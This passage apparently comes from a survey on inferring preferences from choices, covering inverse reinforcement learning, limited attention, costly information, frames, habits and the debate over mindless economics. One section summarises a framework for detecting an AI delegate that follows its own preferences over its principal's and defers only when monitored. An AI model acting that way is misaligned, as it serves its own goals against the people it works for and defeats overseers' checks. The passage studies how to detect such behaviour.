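But the policy contains these details too, because it specifies what each person would pay in every situation. If goals and biases produce human behaviour, the shortest program for the policy might calculate that behaviour from them. The description with no reward would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because it needs the same program plus a few lines. The argument from complexity would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

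Explanations that reverse the signs are harder to rule out, because "take the largest" is as short a rule as "take the smallest". Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer an agent that maximises one reward to an agent that minimises the negative of that reward.

### What assumptions about the planner restore

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they cannot get from observation alone. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

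A wrong assumption about an agent's biases can be worse than no assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

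Shah and colleagues trace the general problem to a 2015 essay by Paul Christiano and try to learn the bias from data. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes planners that change arbitrarily from task to task, but not one that always minimises reward. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

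Rawat and Rust describe a case in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving. Given that goal, the researchers could infer the players' beliefs about their chances from where the players aimed their serves.

Shah and colleagues tested their approach on simulated agents moving around a grid, some short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. They trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning and used it to infer their rewards. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated an exact planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the gains from learning the bias. The added assumptions removed the obvious obstacle to inferring rewards, but they did not make the method accurate.

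A known bias can even make an agent's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality*, published in 2021, gives an example in which an agent near a hole can head for either of two rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't reveal which it prefers. An optimistic agent ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

Even if the agent is assumed to be fully rational, more than one reward function can explain its choices. Suppose a commuter always turns left at a junction, towards a café. The commuter may want coffee, or may like turning left. Both rewards predict the same behaviour as long as the left turn leads to the café. If roadworks reroute the left turn to a car park, a commuter who wants coffee will go another way, but one who likes turning left will still turn left.

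Rawat and Rust give the general form of this problem. Suppose $h$ is any function that gives a number to each situation, and the reward for each action is changed by adding the average value of $h$ in the next situation, multiplied by the agent's discount factor, and subtracting the value of $h$ in the present one. The agent's behaviour stays the same because these changes cancel over time, but predictions based on the new rewards can differ once actions have different consequences. Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation. If they are wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict behaviour after such a change. Observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments is safer, and can identify its rewards up to a constant. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because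 if the agent's planner is unknown, any reward can be paired with a planner that fits the agent's behaviour in every environment.

### When the model of the chooser is slightly wrong

No model of how people choose is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these errors matter less if the aim is only to imitate a person, because the inferred preferences then don't have to be the person's own.

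Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the resulting errors. An error about how noisily a person chooses is harmless under the softmax rule, because it only rescales the rewards. But an arbitrarily small error about how much the person discounts the future, or about the consequences of actions, can produce a reward function that ranks policies very differently from the true one.

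A tiny error can do so much damage because large rewards can cancel out. An agent that values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's is indifferent to gaining 900 today and losing 1,000 tomorrow. At a factor of 0.91, the same exchange is a net loss of 10. If everything else the agent cares about is worth only 1 or 2, this error outweighs it, and with larger sums an even smaller error would do the same. The result shows what can happen when any reward function is possible. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might prevent such cases, provided the true one remains among them.

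Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a small bias can ruin the inference, but their example places the bias at exactly the actions the observer sees. They also show that if the person's behaviour and the observer's model of it both satisfy strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, strong log-concavity means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The condition can fail in simple navigation problems, but in their experiments with simulated biases and real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors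 in the reward.

Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret and that squared error can be misleading. Swapping rewards of 0.01 for tea and −0.01 for coffee changes each number only slightly, but it reverses the ranking of the drinks. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity in the commuter's case. Their result is therefore most useful when the observer already knows enough to rule out very different explanations.

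*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reassuring result under a strong assumption. It assumes that the demonstrator behaves, in every environment studied, as someone with a slightly different reward function would. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does, apart from error due to limited data. A program trained on the purchases of a hiker who slightly overrates nuts should therefore waste about as much money as the hiker.

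## Models that separate preferences from other causes of choice

Economists can model an agent as having stable preferences and one other influence on its choices, such as limited attention or habit, and then work out which choices the model rules out. Often it rules out none at first. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) starts from the problem that ordinary choice data do not separate what people want from what they perceive. A model that puts no limits on perception can explain any choice. To make such models testable, economists must either restrict how the added influence works or record more than the menu and the choice.

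### Limited attention

Suppose a canteen customer picks the best drink they notice. If we put no limits on what they might overlook, every record of their choices fits every ranking of the drinks, because we can always say that the customer noticed only the drink they took.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, add one condition. If the customer overlooks an option, removing it doesn't change which options they notice. Writing $\Gamma(S)$ for the options noticed on menu $S$, the condition is

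$$\Gamma(S)=\Gamma(S\setminus\{x\})\quad\text{whenever } x\notin\Gamma(S).$$

This condition holds for people who don't realise they are overlooking anything and for people who look only at the three cheapest products. It also holds for people who weigh the effort of examining each option against the likely benefit, unless the menu itself carries information, as it did for the diner who saw snails and frog's legs. It can fail in a crowded shop, where removing some unnoticed products may make another one easier to see.

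The condition lets us learn from a changed choice. Suppose the customer makes these choices:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| tea, coffee, water | tea |
| tea, coffee | tea |
| coffee, water | coffee |
| tea, water | water |

When coffee runs out, the customer switches from tea to water. If they had overlooked the coffee on the full menu, its absence would not have changed their choice. They must therefore have noticed it, and since they chose tea anyway, they prefer tea to coffee.

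Every ranking that fits the record puts tea above coffee, but water could come first, second or last. They may like water best, then tea, then coffee, and overlook the water whenever there is coffee. Or they may like tea best, then coffee, then water, and overlook the tea only when water is the sole alternative.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that this kind of inference, extended along chains, recovers every preference the model can reveal. Their test requires a choice $c(T)$ from every menu $T$. Whenever removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the observer ranks the original choice above the removed option. The choices fit the model exactly when these rankings contain no cycle. An equivalent condition is a weaker version of the weak axiom: every set $S$ contains an option $x^*$ such that, for every menu $T$ that includes $x^*$,

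$$c(T)\in S \ \text{ and }\ c(T)\neq c(T\setminus\{x^*\})\quad\text{imply}\quad c(T)=x^*.$$

Dropping the requirement that removing $x^*$ changes the choice gives the ordinary weak axiom.

With only three options, no record can fail this test. The observer can infer a preference only by removing a drink from the full menu, and every such inference ranks the same drink above another, so the inferred preferences cannot form a cycle. With four options, the model can fail. Suppose the customer chooses tea from tea, coffee and water, but water when coffee is removed. They also choose coffee from tea, coffee and juice, but juice when tea is removed. The first change implies that they prefer tea to coffee, and the second implies that they prefer coffee to tea.

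In this model, an observer learns nothing about the preferences of a customer whose choices satisfy the ordinary weak axiom, because removing an unchosen drink never changes what the customer takes. The customer might be choosing their favourite every time, or might notice only the drink they end up with. Masatlioglu and colleagues can therefore infer preferences only from choices that are irrational under the standard theory.

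One such pattern is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior product, or decoy, makes a similar but better product more popular. Suppose a shopper chooses a cheap camera over an expensive one, but switches to the expensive one when the shop adds a worse camera at the same high price. In the model, this switch can happen because the decoy draws attention to the expensive camera. The model then implies that the shopper prefers the expensive camera to the decoy, but we can't infer which of the two original cameras the shopper prefers.

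### Recording the search

Another way to separate attention from preference is to observe people while they decide. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, study an agent who examines options one after another and always keeps the best one found so far. This model fits any record of final choices alone, so Caplin and Dean add data on what the agent would have chosen at each earlier moment.

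They describe an experiment, designed with Daniel Martin, to collect such data. Subjects look through a set of lotteries and click on the one they currently like best, changing their selection as often as they wish. The experimenters record the selection at a random, unannounced moment. Since any selection might be the one recorded, subjects have a reason to switch whenever they find a better lottery.

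A subject who replaces lottery A with lottery B must have seen both, so they prefer B. Caplin and Dean prove that the model fits exactly when these replacements form no cycle. (Lotteries selected at the same time count as equally good, and cycles made up only of such ties are allowed.) A subject who switches from A to B in one set and from B to A in another would violate this condition. But a subject who ends up with A in one set and B in another might have found them in a different order.

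Choices reveal more about an agent's preferences if we assume a rule for when the agent stops searching. Suppose the agent stops as soon as they find something good enough, and otherwise examines everything. If they choose an option that isn't good enough, they must have seen the whole menu, so they prefer that option to everything else on it.

Caplin and Dean show that changes in search order can make choices appear random and sensitive to how options are presented, even when preferences stay fixed. Search order can also produce status quo bias if people examine what they already have first. This adds another explanation for the office worker who refuses to change desks. The worker may find the current desk good enough and never look at the other.

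### Costly information

People may also notice every option but not know how good each one is. Suppose a canteen puts two identical flasks on the counter. One contains tea, which is equally likely to be in the left flask or the right, and the other is empty. A customer can inspect the flasks for as long as they like before choosing one, and wins a prize if they pick the tea.

A record of choices alone might show that the customer picks each flask half the time, which looks like guessing. Caplin and Dean's *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* uses data that also record the state of the world, which here is the tea's location. It writes $P_A(a\mid\omega)$ for how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $\omega$ when facing decision problem $A$. If the customer picks the left flask 90% of the time when it contains the tea and 10% when it doesn't,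 they are clearly paying attention.

The model assumes that the agent decides how much information to gather, at a cost, and then takes the best action given what it has learned. The observer knows the agent's utilities and how likely each state is, but not the cost of information. The observer can test the model by checking two conditions.

The condition called no improving action switches (NIAS) requires that the agent could not do better by replacing one action with another every time it takes it. If $\mu(\omega)$ is the probability of state $\omega$ and $u(a,\omega)$ is the utility of action $a$ in that state, then for every action $a$ the agent takes and every alternative $b$,

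$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,P_A(a\mid\omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega)-u(b,\omega)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Suppose the customer picks the left flask 30% of the time when it contains the tea and 60% of the time when it is empty. With a prize worth 1, the sum is $0.5\times0.3-0.5\times0.6=-0.15$. The customer would have won more often by taking the right flask whenever they were about to pick the left one. A lack of information can't explain this mistake, because whatever led them to the left flask was evidence that the tea was in the right one.

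The condition called no improving attention cycles (NIAC) compares different decision problems. Suppose the customer finds the tea 90% of the time when the prize is worth 1, but only 60% of the time when it is worth 10. They win an average of $0.9\times1+0.6\times10=6.9$ from one round of each. If they had swapped their attention between the two problems, they would have won an average of $0.6\times1+0.9\times10=9.6$. The swap would not have cost any more, because the customer would have gathered the same information in total, so no cost of information can justify their choices.

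In general, let $\pi_k$ be the information revealed by the agent's choices in problem $A_k$, and let $G(A,\pi)$ be the highest average utility the agent could get in problem $A$ with information $\pi$. For every cycle of problems $A_1,\dots,A_K$, with $\pi_{K+1}=\pi_1$, NIAC requires

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(A_k,\pi_k)\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} G(A_k,\pi_{k+1}).$$

Both conditions hold exactly when some cost of information explains the data. The argument assumes that the same information has the same cost in every problem. A customer who is more tired when the prize is large could fail NIAC even while choosing optimally given how tired they are.

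Data that pass the test also put limits on the cost of information. Suppose the customer finds the tea 60% of the time for a prize worth 1 and 90% of the time for a prize worth 10. They didn't make the effort to improve from 60% to 90% when it would have added 0.3 to their average winnings, but they did when it added 3. The extra information must therefore cost them between 0.3 and 3.

The choices may not show everything the agent learned. Caplin and Dean prove that the agent's actual information must be at least as good as the information its choices reveal. For example, a customer might learn exactly how heavy each flask is but use this only to pick the heavier one.

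### Frames and conditions of choice

An agent's choice can depend on how the options are presented, as well as on its attention and information. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe each choice by a menu $A$ and a frame $f$. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but should make no difference to a rational judgement of the options, such as the order of a list, a default option or a deadline. The observer has to decide which information should make no difference. For example, when a matchmaker chooses a woman's husband, Salant and Rubinstein don't count her identity as a frame, because it is a good reason to choose differently for different women.

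In one version of their model, each frame triggers its own ranking, and the agent picks the option that ranks highest. If the observer records the frame and the agent chooses from every menu, the agent passes the test when a single ranking explains all the choices made within each frame. Suppose a customer chooses tea when offered tea, coffee and water, but coffee when offered only tea and coffee. If tea was the default both times, the customer fails, because no single ranking produces both choices. If the default had changed between the two choices, the customer would have passed. Passing therefore gives the observer a ranking for each frame, but does not show which of them, if any, reflects what the customer really wants.

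Some reactions to frames don't fit this version. Suppose a customer reads only the first two drinks on a list and likes tea best, then coffee, then water. If the list is water, coffee, tea, the customer takes coffee. If the canteen runs out of water, the customer reads as far as tea and takes that. The frame is the number of drinks they read, which stayed at two, but their choice between coffee and tea reversed.

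If the observer doesn't record the frame, the model can't be tested without further restrictions. Salant and Rubinstein prove that any pattern of choices, including different choices from the same menu, could come from some set of unseen frames. Choices can also pass the test for utility maximisation perfectly even when the frame determines them. If a customer always takes the first drink on the list, and the canteen uses every possible order, the customer eventually takes every drink from every menu. An observer who ignores the lists would conclude that the customer is indifferent among all the drinks.

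When choices depend on the frame, it is unclear which should count as evidence of what is good for the person. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose counting only comparisons that hold under all conditions. They call $x$ unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. They show that under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, so economists can use it to compare policies without a theory of why the choices vary.

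One objection is that the relation may leave out too many comparisons to guide anyone. The office worker who refuses a bonus of 1 to move in either direction chose A over "B plus 1" in one condition and would choose "B plus 1" over A in the other, so $P^*$ doesn't rank them. An employer who wants to know whether to make everyone move for a bonus of 1 gets no answer. Adding conditions can't help, because a new condition may contradict a comparison but can never create one. The relation is empty for the customer who always takes the first drink listed.

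Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion is "not universally discerning" and suggest refining it. For example, an observer might discard choices made by people who misunderstood their options, like the hiker who misjudged the nuts. This can restore some comparisons, but the observer needs evidence beyond the choices themselves to know who misunderstood. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the choice-based approach by arguing that useful theories of behaviour generally predict fairly coherent choices. Where that is true, $P^*$ will rank many options, but it may rank very few when a single influence is strong, as in the desk example.

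Masatlioglu and colleagues show that the relation $P^*$ can also rank options wrongly. In their example, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. We can call the four products tea, muesli, rice and cornflakes, from the shopper's most to least preferred. The supermarket always puts cornflakes and rice in the first aisle when it has them. Muesli goes there only if the cornflakes have sold out, because both come in big boxes, and tea goes there only if there is still space. The shopper therefore never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock, and buys cornflakes when the only other product in stock is muesli. As a result, $P^*$ ranks cornflakes above muesli, although the shopper prefers muesli.

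The attention model gets the ranking right. When all four products are in stock, the shopper buys rice. Without cornflakes, they buy muesli, so they must prefer rice to cornflakes. If the rice sells out too, they buy tea, so they must prefer muesli to rice, and therefore muesli to cornflakes. But an observer can draw this conclusion only if they know that attention works as the model assumes. Bernheim and Rangel were trying to avoid that kind of assumption.

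### Habits

To test for habits, economists need to follow the same person over time. The simplest starting point is a model without habits, in which a shopper can save and borrow freely and maximises the sum of each period's utility. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Martin Browning with a test of this model in 1989. The test is stricter than GARP. Because the shopper can move money between periods to raise total utility, an extra unit of money must add the same utility in every period. The multipliers $\lambda^t$ in the Afriat inequalities must therefore all be equal, and no loop of cost differences may have a negative total.

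Suppose a customer buys three cups of coffee one week at 1 each and five cups the next week at 2 each, with both prices in today's money. These purchases satisfy GARP, because five cups would have cost more than the customer spent in the first week. But they fail Browning's test, because the customer thought two more cups were not worth an extra 2 in the first week, then paid an extra 4 for them in the second. The loop has steps of +2 and −4, for a total of −2.

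Ian Crawford's *Habits Revealed* (2010) allows utility in each period to depend on how much of a habit-forming good the person consumed in the period before. A cup of coffee then has two effects, one on today's enjoyment and one on next week's. Crawford's test splits the price $p_t$ into a part for each effect:

$$p_t=\rho^{\,0}_t+\rho^{\,1}_{t+1}.$$

Here $\rho^{\,0}_t$ is the value of the last cup's immediate enjoyment and $\rho^{\,1}_{t+1}$ is the value of its effect on the next period, in today's money. The second part is negative if drinking coffee now makes the person worse off later. Each period's bundle includes the previous period's coffee, and the record passes if some way of splitting the prices removes every negative loop.

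In our example, suppose each cup makes the customer worse off by 2 the following week, perhaps because of cravings. A cup in the first week then costs 3 in total, 1 in money and 2 in cravings. If the customer leaves the canteen for good after the second week and has no later cravings, a cup that week costs only the 2 in money. The customer bought three cups when each cost 3 and five when each cost 2, which is consistent. This explanation assumes that the customer plans ahead.

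With only two purchases, a strong enough craving can always explain the violation, so the habit model rules nothing out. Longer records restrict it, because each week's coffee counts as present consumption in one week and past consumption in the next, and the two parts of its value must add up to the price. In 2013, Thomas Demuynck and Ewout Verriest extended the test to habits that build up over many periods and fade gradually. This relaxes Crawford's assumption that the past stops mattering after one period, but it makes the test easier to pass, so a higher pass rate would not by itself show that habits last longer than that.

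### An AI delegate with preferences of its own

A choice can also reflect the preferences of more than one agent. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI agent that chooses on behalf of a person, its principal. Sometimes the AI follows the principal's preferences, and sometimes it follows its own. The probability that it picks option $x$ from menu $S$ is

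$$\alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{u(S)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{v(S)}.$$

The function $u$ is the principal's utility, $v$ is the AI's own utility, and $u(S)$ and $v(S)$ are their totals over all the options on the menu $S$. The parameter $\alpha$, which Suleymanov calls compliance, is the probability that the AI defers to the principal. Alignment is how similar $u$ and $v$ are. Each fraction follows the Luce rule, under which an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to its utility. This is the softmax rule in different notation, and it makes ratios of utilities meaningful, which they are not when utility is ordinal.

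Under the Luce rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the same on every menu. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A delegate that switches between two different utility functions will generally violate it. In Suleymanov's example, with drinks as the options, an observer sees these frequencies:

| Menu | Drink | Principal | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
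| tea, coffee, water | tea | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| | coffee | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | water | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| tea, coffee | tea | 3/5 | 7/15 |
| | coffee | 2/5 | 8/15 |

The principal takes tea and coffee in a ratio of 3 to 2 on both menus. The delegate takes them equally often when there is water, but in a ratio of 7 to 8 when there isn't. To find $\alpha$, we can subtract the principal's share from the delegate's choices. What remains comes from the delegate's own utility, so it must have the same ratio of tea to coffee on both menus:

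$$\frac{\tfrac13-\tfrac12\alpha}{\tfrac13-\tfrac13\alpha}=\frac{\tfrac7{15}-\tfrac35\alpha}{\tfrac8{15}-\tfrac25\alpha}.$$

The only solution is $\alpha=\tfrac12$, so the delegate defers half the time. When it chooses for itself from the full menu, it picks tea with probability 1/6, coffee with probability 1/3 and water with probability 1/2. Its utilities for the three drinks are in the ratio 1:2:3 and the principal's are in the ratio 3:2:1, so its ranking is the reverse of the principal's.

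This method fails if the delegate chooses exactly as the principal would, because the delegate may share the principal's preferences or may have quite different ones and always defer. Suleymanov points out that a later drop in compliance would do no harm if the delegate shares the principal's preferences, but even a small drop could do a lot of harm if its preferences are very different.

An observer who sees only the delegate's choices cannot tell whether $u$ or $v$ belongs to the principal, because a delegate that follows $u$ three quarters of the time and $v$ the rest produces the same data in either case. Suleymanov proves that if there are at least four options and the delegate's choices violate the independence condition, the observer can recover both functions and how often the delegate uses each, except in rare special cases. The observer can then measure how far the two sets of preferences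 differ without knowing whose they are.

Suleymanov suggests comparing an AI's compliance in the laboratory and in ordinary use, to detect whether it defers only when someone is monitoring it. This would require the observer to know which function is the principal's, perhaps from the principal's own choices in the laboratory.

These results depend heavily on the formula, which assumes that the delegate defers equally often on every menu. This excludes an AI that obeys in trivial matters and follows its own preferences when the stakes are high. The formula also treats everything that doesn't come from the principal as the AI's own preference. If a delegate followed instructions three quarters of the time and otherwise picked at random because of a software fault, the fault would appear in the model as a utility function that gives every option the same score.

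### What each added cause costs

Every cause that economists add to a model allows choices that plain utility maximisation forbids, but specifying the cause more narrowly rules some of them out again. The customer who found the tea 60% of the time for a prize of 1 and 90% of the time for a prize of 10 satisfied both conditions for costly information. Many economists use a narrower model of costly information, the Shannon model, in which the cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty, measured by entropy. For the two flasks, this model implies that the odds of finding the tea are $e^{r/\kappa}$ to 1, where $r$ is the prize and $\kappa$ is the cost per unit of information. A 60% success rate for the small prize means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the odds for the large prize should be $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is a success rate of 98%. The customer's 90% success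 rate refutes the Shannon model, although it fits the general one.

More observations can also restore a model's testable content, but models with hidden causes often need a great deal of data. The test for limited attention requires a choice from every menu, and de Clippel and Rozen (2021) note in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that ten options produce 1,013 menus with at least two options each. With fewer observations, an observer can easily accept a model that the choices contradict. Under plain utility maximisation, a ranking that fits the recorded choices also determines what the agent would choose from any other menu. Under other models, an explanation may fit every recorded choice and still allow no choice from a menu the observer hasn't seen.

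De Clippel and Rozen give an example with five options and six recorded menus:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| A, D | D |
| D, E | E |
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, D | A |
| B, C, D | B |
| B, D, E | D |

The limited-attention model is false for this agent, even though one explanation of its choices satisfies the attention condition within the six menus. That explanation ranks the options A, C, D, B, E, from best to worst, and assumes that the agent overlooks everything better than what it takes. The model fails because it implies two different choices from B and C alone. Removing C from the menu A, C, D changes the choice from A to D, so the agent prefers A to C. Since it took C from A, B and C, it must have overlooked A there, and removing A would make no difference. It should therefore take C from B and C. Similarly, removing B from the menu B, D, E changes the choice from D to E, so the agent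 prefers D to B. It must have overlooked D when it took B from B, C and D, so it should take B from B and C.

According to de Clippel and Rozen, earlier researchers who tested limited attention on incomplete records would have accepted these choices, because they checked only the menus in the data. The correct test is whether the recorded choices could be part of a complete set of choices that fits the model. For limited attention, this test is NP-hard, so no method can carry it out quickly for every record unless P = NP. The test is difficult because a changed choice may have several explanations. If an agent takes A from A, B, D and E, but B from A and B, it must prefer A to D or to E, but the observer can't tell which.

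The test becomes much easier if, whenever choices from two menus violate the weak axiom, the observer also records a choice from the options the menus have in common. In the example, the agent takes C from A, B and C, and B from B, C and D. The menus share B and C, and either choice from that pair would have exposed the contradiction. Some other models can be tested without these extra observations. De Clippel and Rozen show that one model of choice overload, in which people overlook options on long menus, is as easy to test on a limited record as utility maximisation.

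Economists disagree about whether to collect data other than choices. Caplin and Dean describe an objection by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argue that economic models are meant only to explain choices, so other evidence can neither confirm nor refute them. On this view, economists can use choices to decide between models that predict different choices, and have no reason to care which model is true when the predictions are the same.

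Caplin and Dean accept part of this objection. They agree that it isn't enough to compare brain scans or search records informally with a model that makes no predictions about them, so they build the new data into the model, where the data can contradict it. But they argue that such data help economists choose among a very large number of models, and that knowing how people reach decisions may produce models that work in more situations. The objection is also weaker when two models make the same predictions only about the choices people have faced so far. Worker A, who stays at a desk because moving is hard work, and worker B, who stays because they never looked at the other desk, make the same choice until the employer offers to show it to them.

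## Whether preferences are patterns in choice or causes of it

Suppose two computer programs order drinks from menus that offer one or more of tea, coffee and water. The first stores the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for the three drinks and orders the available drink with the highest number. The second stores a list of the seven possible menus, with a drink to order from each, and does not compare the drinks. Both order tea if it is available, otherwise coffee, otherwise water, so the same utility functions rationalise their choices.

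The programs share all their preferences if a preference is a pattern in an agent's choices, but they may not if it is something inside the agent that helps to cause those choices. Beck separates this question from two other things called revealed preference theory: a set of tools for fitting utility functions to choices, and a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence. An economist can use Afriat's construction while rejecting both the rule and the view that preferences are just patterns in choice.

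### The argument for leaving causes out

Many economists deliberately leave the causes of choice out of their theories. The best-known defence of this practice is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005), a response to neuroeconomics, which uses psychology and brain measurements to study economic decisions.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the essay: that economists should test theories only against choices, that a theory's content consists only of what it implies about choices, and that a theory should represent choices as the maximisation of something. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which means that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory for economics. On this view, a theory inspired by brain research adds nothing unless it predicts different choices, and economists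 can then test it without the brain data.

Gul and Pesendorfer compare two statements about risk aversion in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, the slides for a talk. Neuroeconomists had written that much risk aversion comes from fear, which they traced largely to the amygdala, a brain region. A finance textbook defines a risk-averse person as someone whose utility function for money is concave, meaning that they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that these statements cannot conflict, because the term means something different in each field. An economist who calls someone risk-averse makes no claim about the amygdala, so no discovery about the amygdala can prove the economist wrong.

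Gul and Pesendorfer also reverse the argument. If drug addicts' purchases satisfied the strong axiom, nobody would conclude that addicts have no limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. Gul and Pesendorfer think it is just as absurd to use brain science to refute a theory of choice. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes this passage in a post on Econlib (2006), largely accepts the argument for evidence about the brain, but not for evidence about the mind. Economists' models often include assumptions about how likely people think various events are, and psychologists test such assumptions. Caplan argues that if the assumptions are false, economists can't defend them by saying that the evidence came from another field.

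Gul and Pesendorfer see no economic difference between the two drink programs. This view lets economists apply one theory to shoppers, firms and programs without knowing how any of them decides. But it assumes that a theory is only about the evidence for it, which Dietrich and List reject. Archaeologists' evidence consists of broken pots and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List add that a science gains evidence as its instruments improve, so even if economists once had only choices to work with, they need not restrict themselves to choices now.

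### Using the brain to predict choices

Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that Gul and Pesendorfer have defined economics to exclude evidence other than choices, and that nobody can refute a definition. For him, economics aims to predict important choices and assess policies, and he asks whether brain data can help. Past choices are a poor guide to how people will respond to a product unlike any they have bought, such as a genetically engineered food.

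Gul and Pesendorfer objected that neuroeconomists had no example of using brain imaging to measure a quantity in a model of choice. Camerer points to his study with Ming Hsu and others of ambiguity aversion, which is a reluctance to bet when the odds are unknown. They estimated each subject's ambiguity aversion from choices about money, and found that subjects with less of it also had less activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Extending this trend to zero activity gave a predicted value of 0.85 for patients with damage to the region, and the patients' own choices gave a value of 0.82.

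This result shows that brain data can help predict choices, though it is only one close match. The researchers still needed choices, first to estimate ambiguity aversion and then to check the prediction, so the result does not show that economists can do without them. Gul and Pesendorfer could therefore accept it as a new prediction that passed a test against choices. But the scans supplied the number that the researchers tested, so they did more than inspire a theory.

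Camerer also discusses American tourists in London, who often look left before crossing the road although the traffic comes from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that crossing only when no car is coming may not be on these tourists' menu of available options. Camerer compares the mistake to one people make when naming the colour of the ink a word is printed in. If the word "green" is in black ink, many people say "green" before correcting themselves. In both cases, people must make an effort to override an automatic response. This explanation predicts that tourists will make more mistakes while talking on the phone, and fewer with practice. An economist could describe this as a menu that shrinks and grows, but would need psychology to know when it does.

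Other critics question Gul and Pesendorfer's view of which facts are relevant to economics. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, argue that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process information but not others. Clarke, in *Neuroeconomics and Confirmation Theory*, thinks that some defences of neuroeconomics fail to persuade sceptics because they assume that economists want deep explanations of choice in general. He argues that brain data can be evidence even if economics has much narrower aims.

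Caplin and Dean, who want economists to build new kinds of data into their models, show how to do this for dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine signals how much better or worse an outcome is than expected. Suppose a canteen customer receives tea or water by lottery. With only two possible prizes, Caplin and Dean prove that this hypothesis fits the measurements exactly when three conditions hold:

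- A drink that the customer was certain to get produces the same response, whether it is tea or water.
- If tea produces a stronger response than water in one lottery, it does so in every lottery that could give either.
- If winning tea produces a stronger response in one lottery than in another, so does winning water.

These conditions restrict measurements of dopamine much as GARP restricts purchases, and an experiment could violate any of them.

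A model that predicts response times as well as choices would also separate the two drink programs. Suppose the calculating program takes one second to check each drink, while the lookup program takes one second to find any menu. On the full menu of three drinks, the calculating program takes three seconds and the lookup program takes one. Knowing these times helps predict choices too. If the canteen lists water, coffee and tea in that order and allows only two seconds, the calculating program will check only the first two drinks and order coffee, while the lookup program will still order tea.

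### Evidence that economists already use

Schipper (2010) argues in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that economists already rely on evidence other than choices. Gul and Pesendorfer define a person's welfare by what the person chooses. Schipper imagines a black box that selects x when it could have selected y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, x is better than y for whatever is inside. If we open the box and find a machine, most economists would deny that it has any welfare. They must therefore have assumed that the chooser was human, which the choice did not show.

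Other choices could not have shown it either, because for any set of choices from finitely many options, someone can build a machine that stores the choices and repeats them, as the lookup program does. In Schipper's example, an economist named Bob wants to know from Ann's choices alone whether she is human. He offers her 100 dollars for saying yes, provided that no odd number is the sum of two even numbers. An educated person sees at once that there is no such number. A machine that searches for one by checking every number in turn never finishes, so it never says yes. But a machine that says yes to everything would pass the test. Bob could catch that machine by reversing the bet, but another machine would pass both tests.

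Schipper also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of axioms. Such a procedure could also determine whether any given program will stop running, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Two points weaken this result as an objection to Gul and Pesendorfer. The problem arises because a machine may run forever without choosing, and it disappears if we set a time limit and test every menu. The problem also remains for someone who can read the machine's code, so evidence other than choices does not remove it. Schipper acknowledges both points, but replies that the theory of choice gives no reason to set one time limit instead of another.

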